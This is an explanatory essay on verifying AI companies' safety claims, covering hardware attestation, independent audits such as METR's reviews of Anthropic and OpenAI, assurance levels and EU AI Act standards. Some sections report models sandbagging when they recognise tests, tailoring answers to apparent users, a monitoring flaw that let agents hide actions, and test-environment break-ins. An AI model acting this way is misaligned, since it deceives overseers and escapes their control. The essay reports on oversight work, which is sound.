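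Cost is a good argument against proving every reply, since few companies would buy 72 times as many GPUs, but a weaker one against random checks or attestation. Building controls into chips could also be fairly cheap. One design adds 10,000 small security blocks to each chip using less than 1% of its area, although Ansari suspects that properly protected blocks would need more space.

The most serious political objection is about who controls the chips. Some proposals go beyond verification and would let an authority slow down or disable a chip whose licence had expired. Most advanced chips depend on companies in the United States and allied countries, so other countries could reasonably fear that the US government would switch off their data centres in a dispute. Supporters reply that disabling a chip could require the approval of a majority of governments, but nobody has designed such a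 system in detail.

Verification doesn't require remote control. A chip can sign a report of what it is running, which is called attestation, without giving anyone the power to stop it. Nuclear inspectors, similarly, have never been able to shut down a reactor remotely. Governments that reject remote control might still accept attestation if they could examine the chip's design and were satisfied that it had no hidden off switch.

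## What can independent auditors establish that technical records cannot?

Suppose every record in Company X's chain is genuine. The hashes match, an outside witness holds the log's hashes, and attested servers are running the weights that the laboratory tested. A verifier still wouldn't know whether the tests measured anything important (part (e) of the example claim), whether the monitor catches much when it is on, or whether Company X left something out. To assess these things, someone has to examine the company and make a judgement.

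Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's specific claims and to evaluate its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Technical records can support part of the verification but very little of the evaluation.

### Do the tests measure what matters?

*Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, by Ryan, describes a post in which Anthropic acknowledged that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests. The score can change if the questions are multiple-choice instead of open-ended, or if the answer options appear in a different order.

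A test can also reward the wrong behaviour. One common measure is the refusal rate, the share of requests that a model turns down. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on this measure but would not direct anyone in a crisis towards help.

A high refusal rate can mislead even when refusing is right. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time, someone who asks 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, assuming the attempts are independent. Attackers can also build up to a request over several messages, which a one-message test would miss. An attested test report would prove that the 99% figure was real, but an auditor who read the questions and asked a specialist how attackers behave could explain why it isn't reassuring.

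Auditors have more trouble with models that behave differently during tests. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic concedes its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. A model that recognises a test could hide a dangerous ability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported that models also adapt their answers to who the user appears to be. Answers tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work at an AI lab (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). The effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones don't.

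Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behavior when it hasn't detected that it is being observed. Conversations from a company's ordinary logs would be one source of such samples. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, was less convinced, because sampling past conversations doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems.

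### Are the controls good enough?

A log can show that a monitor was on, but someone has to try to get past the monitor to learn what it misses. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, another safety group, examined OpenAI's internal monitoring system in July and August 2026. They found a flaw that AI agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The monitor could have been on while agents exploited the flaw. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

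An auditor can also find out which deployments aren't monitored. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that Anthropic disclosed gaps in its monitoring in an October filing for its planned stock market listing. The monitoring doesn't cover every internal and external deployment, and it may miss subtle misbehaviour. If Company X has similar gaps, "it is being monitored" could be true of its public chatbot but not of a copy that its researchers use. That copy wouldn't appear in the monitor's log, but an auditor might learn about it by asking each team what it was running.

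Some of what makes controls work is hard to record. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in protest in 2026. Thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* reports that Robinson never knowingly met a colleague there with experience of making aircraft fly safely or keeping nuclear reactors from melting down. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI agreed that AI companies hadn't adopted enough professional safety engineering from other fields. An auditor could discover this sort of weakness through a few interviews, but even a perfect set of hashes would not reveal it.

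### Was anything left out?

By the end of July 2026, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts, records of what its models did during cybersecurity tests, and found the first three of the four break-ins it has disclosed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company noticed this set, which contained the fourth break-in, in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

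METR didn't discover the omission, but Anthropic might not have found it then without having to prepare the material for an outsider.

Anthropic next searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious. An audit team of six would need almost 13 years to repeat the review by hand, with each person reading one flagged transcript a minute for eight hours a day, 250 days a year.

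A random sample of transcripts would probably miss break-ins this rare, so the auditor would do better to test the search itself. The auditor could hide 50 staged break-ins among the transcripts and count how many the search finds. This would give a fair idea of how often the search misses break-ins like the staged ones, but not of how often it misses kinds that nobody has thought to stage.

### Four levels of assurance

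Two audits can reach the same conclusion based on very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information | Much of what the company provides | Mainly how a particular system behaves |
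| AAL-2 | More non-public information, from across the company | Less of what the company states | How well the company manages its risks as a whole |
| AAL-3 | Deeper access to systems and processes | Fewer assumptions again | The same, with greater confidence |
| AAL-4 | The deepest access | Not the company's honesty | That the company hasn't deceived the auditor in any way that matters |

At AAL-1, the laboratory that tested Company X's weights could report that file a83f scored below the danger threshold, but might have to take the company's word that a83f is the file in use. At AAL-2, an auditor would also read internal records, interview the people who run the monitor, and ask whether the company has a stronger model that it uses only in-house. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole organisation because models can cause harm without going on sale.

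They describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged that the top two levels were not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and called for research and early trials.

An AAL-4 auditor would have to rule out a second set of servers, a hidden training run and forged records. Neither hardware attestation nor proof-of-training can yet do this for a frontier developer.

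Some of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which already assess AI models and would benefit from more auditing. This is a reason to be careful with the paper's case for more audits. It matters less for the claim that the top levels are out of reach, since would-be auditors have little to gain from admitting what they can't do.

### Which records would help an auditor?

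Better technical records could move an audit up the scale, because the auditor would have to take less on trust. They would also leave the auditor more time for the questions that need an expert.

| What the company says | Record that would support it | What the auditor still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| "We serve the model you tested" | Matching hashes from the laboratory and attested servers | Whether a later change to the filters matters |
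| "We reported every test run" | Attested runs, with questions that the laboratory unlocks only once | Whether the questions fit the danger |
| "The monitor was on" | Numbered conversations and a log whose hashes an outsider holds | Whether the monitor catches enough |
| "No other model reached the internet" | Firewall records from every test network | Whether the list of networks is complete |
| "We declared all our training" | Chip, billing and electricity records | Whether unexplained use was training |

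The firewall records might have exposed Anthropic's missing transcripts sooner, because they would have listed internet connections whether or not anyone expected a test to have access.

Chiodo told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that giving them a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing, because they can't get anything done. An employee can tell them which ten documents matter, or that a team stopped using the official process months ago.

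### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's work on Anthropic is the most detailed public test of what an outside reviewer can add. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report and argued in one section that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims. A verifier could check parts of some of them against records, such as a description of what the monitoring does. No record could settle the seventh claim, that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, because someone has to judge whether Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways its models could do serious harm.

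The third claim is that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, and unknown to the company, is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, the way it trained the models in question, and its alignment tests of them. It says each line makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

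Four moderate pieces of evidence can together be strong evidence, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose a badly misaligned model had a 30% chance of passing each of four checks. If the checks were independent, it would pass all four less than 1% of the time. If they always failed together because of one trick, such as recognising tests, the figure would stay at 30%. A reviewer has to judge which case is closer to the truth.

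*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of that section, published on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". They did not have the wider access to the company that Anthropic had since offered to outside evaluators.

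Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

The reasons for the verdict matter as much as the verdict itself. If good safeguards kept the risk low, they might also work for the next model. But if the risk was low because the models weren't capable enough to do much damage, the review becomes less reassuring as Anthropic's models become more capable.

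The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report would therefore have overestimated the monitoring and been unable to tell.

METR had made a similar distinction between a conclusion and the case for it in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report. In that report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research, based partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to establish much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

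METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests. A record of the survey could have proved that nobody had altered the answers, but METR had to read the answers to notice that one was missing and that the rest were weak evidence.

### More access, and more redactions

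METR's next assessment went much further. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave them training metrics, test results for internal models, forecasts and interviews with employees.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports an estimate that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR cautioned that the figure may apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade.

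Anthropic's policy commitments include an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. After reading the assessment and the policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR said it looked as though the models had crossed a threshold that the policy describes as "dramatic acceleration", a term the company and its reviewers could interpret differently even if they agreed on every number.

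The terms of METR's two Anthropic reviews and the OpenAI pilot were quite different.

| | Anthropic, misalignment | OpenAI, monitoring | Anthropic, research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 20 October 2026 | 22 October 2026 | 5 November 2026 |
| What the evaluators saw | The internal risk report | Code, documentation and some technical staff | The private risk report, extensive internal data and staff |
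| Company's power over publication | Veto or redact anything | Redact sensitive information from a broad summary | Redact non-public information |
| Could readers learn about redactions? | Yes, METR reported that there were none | No | Yes, and whether they affected important findings |

In the OpenAI pilot, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received only the summary.

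Deeper access in the November assessment came with limits on publication. METR could publish its overall conclusions, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. According to thezvi, the redactions included an analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. In its summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

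After an audit like this, the public relies on the auditor instead of the company for what it cannot verify itself. The public benefits from that only if the auditor is competent and independent.

### Who chooses, pays and publishes?

Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR relies on donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR therefore has no fee to lose by criticising a company, but it could lose its access, since Anthropic invited it in and could stop inviting it.

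The companies that signed the White House accord are supposed to hire their own auditors by the end of December. An auditor who wants to keep the contract may be tempted to be lenient, and a company that dislikes one auditor's draft can look for another auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms of engagement to prevent such switching, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They also want other ways of paying auditors, to make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

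Auditors can have social as well as financial ties to the companies they audit. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside. Gyges concludes that METR is not meaningfully independent and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

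In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that outside evaluators would work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Krywko reports that Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo worried that auditors who go to Friday staff drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. But Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people, so the access that makes an audit useful can also make it less independent.

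METR's published record is some evidence that Anthropic has not captured it. METR called one of the company's arguments inadequate in May and another in October, and suggested in November that the company's models might have crossed a threshold. But when a company can veto publication, outsiders see only the reviews it allowed. Giving the auditor the right to report redactions is better, because readers at least learn that something is missing. Amodei has said that Anthropic may redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information but can't redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. A third party would have to see the redacted text to know whether the company had followed this rule.

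Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers in October 2026, in the same week that Robinson resigned. thezvi, a critic of OpenAI's safety culture, wrote that the company had felt "forced" to do it. The dismissals alone don't show that OpenAI punished anyone for raising concerns, but an employee who has just seen colleagues lose their jobs may be more guarded in an interview. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing.

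### Six people for one company

Anthropic's arrangement with METR places six researchers inside the company. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed it, but said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier lab. He said they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and things would go unreviewed. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement "the best news I've seen all week".

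Both reactions are reasonable. Six people with deep access can find serious problems, as two people did at OpenAI in three weeks, but they can't show that there are no others.

The shortage is partly a lack of skills. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. The same few groups also keep appearing in company reviews. METR took part in both the Anthropic and the OpenAI reviews. Earlier in 2026, it ran a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes. If METR misses a type of problem, several companies' assessments may miss it too. By comparison, the four largest accounting firms together employ well over a million people, although many work in tax and consulting.

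### Audits required by law

The White House accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, and a company that ignores it breaks no law. Illinois went further in July 2026 by enacting SB 315. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

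If the law requires audits, a company can't cancel them after a bad one. But a yearly audit is slow for this industry, and Brundage and colleagues would combine it with other checks. Auditors would examine slow-moving things like governance periodically, return after a major release or a serious incident, and use automatic monitoring for settings that change from day to day. They would list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when one of them stopped being true.

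The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Government evaluators would address some of Gyges's objections, because the company couldn't choose or remove them. This would be closer to the bank supervision that Amodei cited as a precedent for embedding METR. Krell notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners, whose staff rotate. But government evaluators could also become friends with company staff, and the government would have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

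### How far does the comparison with financial auditing hold?

People who propose AI audits often compare them to financial audits, and the comparison supports the basic idea well. Companies show auditors their contracts, salaries and bank records in confidence, and investors rely on the auditors' short published opinion without seeing those records. The auditors check samples and don't promise to have found every error.

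Financial auditing also shows what can go wrong when the client pays. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. In response, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit, put a committee of each company's board in charge of hiring the auditor, and set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

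The comparison with financial auditing is weaker for evidence. A financial auditor can ask a client's bank how much money is in the account. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after its auditor could not confirm that €1.9 billion of its cash existed. An AI auditor rarely has a comparable outside source. Cloud providers can confirm how many chips a company rented, but no outsider has a second copy of the company's test results or its monitor's logs.

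The comparison between AI audits and financial audits fails most clearly on rules. Suppose a customer pays a company $1.2 million on 1 December for a year's subscription. Under standard accounting rules, the company can normally count only $100,000 as revenue in December, because it has provided one month of the service. Two competent auditors should get the same answer, and if one of them accepts $1.2 million, an inspector can show that this was a mistake.

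AI auditors have no agreed rules for turning evidence into a statement like "the risk is low". Krywko found no standard for what a rigorous audit involves, and METR's researchers disagreed about parts of their November assessment. If two auditors reached opposite conclusions about Anthropic's safeguards, an oversight board would struggle to tell which had done the job badly.

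## Why is it hard to write standards without technical specifications?

Two accountants can agree on a subscription's December revenue because a rule tells them what to count and when. AI auditors would need similar rules, and standards bodies in Europe and elsewhere are trying to write them. So far they have found it easier to agree on how a company should organise its safety work than on how safe its AI system has to be.

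### What a usable standard contains

A usable technical standard has a requirement, a test method and a pass criterion. The European toy standard EN 71-1 has all three. It bans small parts that a child could choke on in toys for children under three. To test a part, an inspector places it in a cylinder 31.7 millimetres wide without squashing it. If the part fits entirely inside, the toy fails. A factory and a customs inspector will get the same result, and the inspector doesn't need to know how the factory is run.

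The European Commission wants AI standards with similar qualities. It described the checklist it will use to assess them in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources.

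A management-system standard sets requirements for the company rather than for its AI systems. The best known for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023. A company that follows it writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, audits its own work and corrects the problems it finds. An outside certifier can then examine the documents, interview staff and issue a certificate.

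Suppose Company X gets a certificate. Its customers learn that the company has a procedure for managing its AI work and that a certifier found the company following it, but not which model the company tested, what the model scored, or whether the threshold made sense. The certificate is still useful because a company with a procedure is less likely to forget a test or ignore a bad result.

The first standard written for the EU's AI Act is also of this kind. EN 18286:2026 covers the quality management systems of AI providers in any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The October 2025 draft, excerpted in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements and has clauses on design, testing, data, suppliers, changes and serious incidents.

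For accuracy, the draft lets the provider comply by using a harmonised standard (if one exists), another standard, or its own solution. Its example is a company that makes AI fall detectors and uses a method it developed in-house after a thorough risk assessment.

The draft also distinguishes verification from validation. Verification confirms that a system meets its specified requirements, while validation also covers whether those requirements are adequate for the intended purpose. For example, a method for measuring nitrogen in water needs separate validation before a laboratory uses it on human blood serum. Part (e) of the example claim raises the same problem of whether the tests measure what matters. A quality management system can require a company to consider that question without providing the answer.

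| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 | Toy cylinder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | How a company manages its AI work | How a provider organises its compliance with the AI Act | The toy |
| Who sets the pass mark for the product | The company | The provider, unless a law or another standard does | The standard |
| Presumption of compliance in EU law | None under the AI Act | Only for the duty to have a quality management system | For the toy rules it covers |

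The Commission considered accepting ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act but decided against it because the standard's concept of risk and overall objective differ from the Act's. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on the organisation's own goals. The draft of EN 18286 defines it as the probability and severity of harm, including interference with people's rights. If a bank's AI system wrongly rejects one good applicant in a hundred, the bank's business suffers only slightly, but a rejected applicant may lose a home. Companies that follow ISO/IEC 42001 also assess AI's effects on people, but those effects are the Act's main concern.

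According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a provider that follows EN 18286 is presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management. The provider still has to show by other means that its system is accurate enough.

### Making "appropriate level of accuracy" testable

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Suppose a company sells a system that analyzes emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest, a use the Act classes as high-risk. A laboratory tests three versions on 10,000 recorded calls, of which 100 were cardiac arrests.

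| Version | Arrests caught | False alarms | Calls classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never raises an alert | 0 | 0 | 99.0% |
| A | 70 | 100 | 98.7% |
| B | 95 | 400 | 96.0% |

If accuracy means the share of calls classified correctly, the useless version scores higher. The Act requires providers to state accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, where the seller of the useless version could truthfully write "99%".

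A better standard would measure both the share of arrests caught and the share of other calls that set off a false alarm. But it would also have to specify how to weigh one against the other. Version B catches 25 more arrests than version A and raises 300 more false alarms, or 12 for each extra arrest. A false alarm may divert an ambulance from someone who needs it. A researcher could estimate how often that happens, but no measurement can determine how many false alarms are acceptable for each extra arrest caught.

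The average may also hide a group for whom the system barely works. Suppose five of the 100 arrests involved callers who spoke a minority language. Version B could catch 94 of the other 95 arrests but only one of these five, for a rate of 95% overall and 20% for the minority-language callers. A standard with a single pass mark would let it through. Setting a pass mark for each group would require many more recordings, since five calls are too few to measure anything reliably, and somebody would have to decide which groups get their own.

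Even the overall result is less certain than it looks. If the pass mark were 90%, a version that caught exactly 90% of arrests in the long run would have about a 6% chance of catching 95 or more in a test of 100. A version slightly worse than the pass mark could easily pass by luck. Testing on 1,000 arrests would reduce this problem, but at the same rate the laboratory would need 100,000 calls to find them.

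A testable version of the phrase would need an answer to each question below. The answers are illustrative.

| Choice | Possible answer | What kind of choice is it? |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a cardiac arrest? | The diagnosis by paramedics or the hospital | Mostly medical |
| Which calls should the laboratory use? | Calls from the region where the buyer will use the system, including 1,000 arrests | Mostly statistical |
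| Which errors matter? | Missed arrests and false alarms, counted separately | Partly a value judgement |
| What is the pass mark? | At least 90% of arrests caught and at most 5% false alarms | A value judgement |
| Which groups get their own pass mark? | Speakers of any language used in at least 2% of calls | A value judgement |
| When must the provider repeat the test? | Every year and after every update | A trade-off between safety and cost |

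Requiring the system to do at least as well as human dispatchers, instead of choosing a number, is also a value judgement, because it accepts however many arrests dispatchers miss now.

Once someone has made all these choices, a laboratory can run the test without anyone arguing about what "appropriate" means. But none of the pass marks would make sense for a hiring tool or a system that grades exams. A standard that covers every sector can specify how to measure accuracy but can hardly set one pass mark for all of them.

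The unfinished standards on accuracy are organised by technique. In July 2026, Luxembourg's quality portal listed separate drafts for computer vision, language processing, and tasks like classification and recommendation (Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026)). Their titles refer to evaluation methods and performance measurement, so the standards may let providers decide what score is good enough.

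The Commission's checklist makes it awkward for drafters to set a pass mark in a standard. In it, the Commission tells them to leave no room for arbitrary choices, but also to avoid interpreting the law. Drafters who defined "appropriate" as 90% would be interpreting the law, but if they left the number out, the provider would choose it.

### How the European standards fell behind

The EU has relied on standards in this way since 1985, when it began limiting many product laws to "essential requirements" and leaving the technical details to standards bodies. The Commission requests a standard, assesses the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. According to the European Commission, a system that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the law, and the burden of proving otherwise shifts to regulators.

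CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The European Commission sent its request for standards on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The request covered ten areas, including risk management, data, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

The standards bodies missed their first deadline, April 2025. That February, about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* recounts that the Commission updated its request in June and moved the deadline to August 2025, which the standards bodies also missed.

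At a meeting on 14–16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to speed up the work (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*). A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the wider working groups could still send final comments on each one. Each draft would then go to public enquiry, where anyone in a member country can comment. If the result was positive, the boards would publish the draft without the usual formal vote. They wanted the standards to be available by the last quarter of 2026.

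EN 18286 went out for public enquiry that autumn. It doesn't seem to have needed the shortcut, because iTeh Standards lists a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026. CEN-CENELEC announced the standard's publication on 30 July. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, the presumption of compliance began on 14 October, after the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal.

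European Parliament Research found that the other standards the Commission requested for high-risk systems were still in development in October. Luxembourg's July list included drafts on risk management, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and dataset quality.

By then the EU had postponed the duties that the standards were meant to support. The rules for uses like hiring and emergency calls now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and the rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. European Parliament Research says the postponement was adopted on 29 May 2026, but the regulation is dated 8 July. The EU published it on 24 July, nine days before the original 2026 deadline.

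The new dates may still be tight. CEN expects to publish the logging standard in mid-2027. EN 18286 took legal effect about 11 weeks after its publication was announced. If the logging standard is published at the end of June 2027 and takes as long, providers will have roughly 11 weeks between its legal effect and the start of their duties. A company that needs to redesign its product would have to start from a draft of the standard.

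### Why the standards were late

Some of the delay had little to do with AI. The Commission made its request more than a year before the EU published the final Act in July 2024, so the committee started drafting standards for a law that was still changing. Once the final text was published, the committee had nine months until the first deadline. When the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, the committee also had to write a new quality management standard instead of adopting an existing one.

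Standards on accuracy, bias and robustness are probably late because the methods for measuring these properties are immature. The first standard to be finished fits this explanation, since it contains no accuracy test that a system has to pass. But immature measurement can't be the whole explanation, because the logging standard is also late and engineers have known how to log events for decades.

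The procedure is slow by design. CEN's members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, and the committee has to work through their comments on each draft and look for consensus. Some European standards also rely on international ones that go through their own rounds of comments. A calendar in the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) had to include assumptions about when the international standards would be ready, and it set strict time limits for resolving comments. The standards bodies chose to use fewer drafters, skip a vote and allow less time for comments, which suggests that they considered the procedure a large part of the problem.

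The evidence for a shortage of experts is more indirect. A 2025 presentation in the Council of the EU's papers asked national standards bodies to support newly appointed experts. The Commission's grants to standards bodies can pay for subcontractors to fill possible gaps in expertise. One EU programme has given more than €7 million to over 900 experts working on digital standards of all kinds, an average of roughly €8,000 each. That might pay for some travel and a few weeks of work, but a large technology company can pay an employee to attend meetings for years.

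Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. The Commission replied that the work needs technical and industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also cited a survey begun in March 2025, in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts.

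The survey's head count doesn't show who wrote the text or attended every meeting, and an "independent" expert might be a consultant with clients in the industry. The Commission has no official statistics on experts' employers. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and under the code of conduct, participants may not reveal one another's affiliations without consent. Outsiders therefore can't verify either side's account of who takes part.

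Even if the complaint is right, companies could influence what a standard requires without making it late. Some companies may benefit from delay, while others may want a clear standard as soon as possible so that they know what to build. The Commission's account of the complaint and of its own reply doesn't show that companies slowed the work down.

### Where the United States stands

The US has no equivalent of the European system for AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, develops methods and guidance but doesn't regulate companies. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary. It groups risk management work under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and, like a management-system standard, lets each organisation decide what counts as passing. The framework lists the lack of consensus on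 reliable measurement methods as one of the difficulties.

NIST has since tried to speed up standards by drafting them itself. In a pilot project that began in 2025, it set out to write "zero drafts" with public comments, then hand them to private standards bodies to take through the usual process. The first subjects included how to document datasets and models and how to test AI systems. Starting with a full draft may save a standards committee months, but the committee still has to reach consensus.

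The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Its testing agreements with frontier developers give it practical experience that most standards committees lack. In January 2026 it published draft guidance on planning, running and reporting automated benchmark tests of language models. The guidance helps make scores comparable, but it doesn't define what score is safe enough. In February the center started an initiative on standards for AI agents.

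The classified threshold and benchmarking process in the June 2026 executive order could come close to a full technical specification for cyber abilities, with a test and a cut-off. But auditors, customers and smaller developers aren't allowed to read it, so they can't use it.

### Should the duties or the specifications come first?

Supporters of flexible duties argue that a law should state the required result and let engineers work out how to achieve it. The EU has regulated product safety this way for four decades. The EN 18286 draft notes that legislators write essential requirements so that an assessor can apply them even when no harmonised standard exists. Companies can meanwhile try different methods and find out which work.

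A precise rule can also go out of date quickly. Several capable Claude models released in 2026 would have fallen below a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations, although the number had looked reasonable as a starting point. A detailed logging standard written in 2023, when few companies used AI agents, might have required a record of every answer but not of the tools a system used. Companies that had built their products around such a standard would then have reason to resist changing it.

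Critics reply that a regulator can't do much with a duty that nobody has specified. Suppose a regulator thinks version A of the emergency system, which misses 30% of cardiac arrests, isn't accurate enough. The company disagrees and hires a statistician who points out how few false alarms the system raises. Without a written 90% threshold, the regulator has to build its case from the beginning against a company that knows the system better.

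The provider, its lawyers or a certifier it pays will often decide what the duty means before a court does, and their reading may become the usual one because everyone copies it. OpenAI defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex in California partly by explaining what an ambiguous sentence in its own framework meant. A large company can afford to develop and defend an interpretation, but a company with ten employees may have to guess or buy one from a consultant.

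Detailed standards can be expensive for small companies too, since a company may have to pay for the document as well as the testing. But at least it can find out what it has to do.

The critics seem to use "specification" to mean both a common way to measure and a pass mark, but a law doesn't have to fix both at once. A regulator could require every provider of emergency-call systems to run the same test on the same kind of sample and publish the results. It could set the pass mark a few years later, when it knows what good systems achieve. Buyers could compare products in the meantime, although some people would rely on systems that later turned out to be below the mark.

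This works only if someone can change the pass mark quickly. EN 18286 took about a year to go from public enquiry to legal effect, and a frontier developer can release several models in that time. Numbers that need frequent revision would be better in a separate document that a regulator can update.

The AI Act lets the Commission do something like this by adopting its own "common specifications" when harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage, but that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

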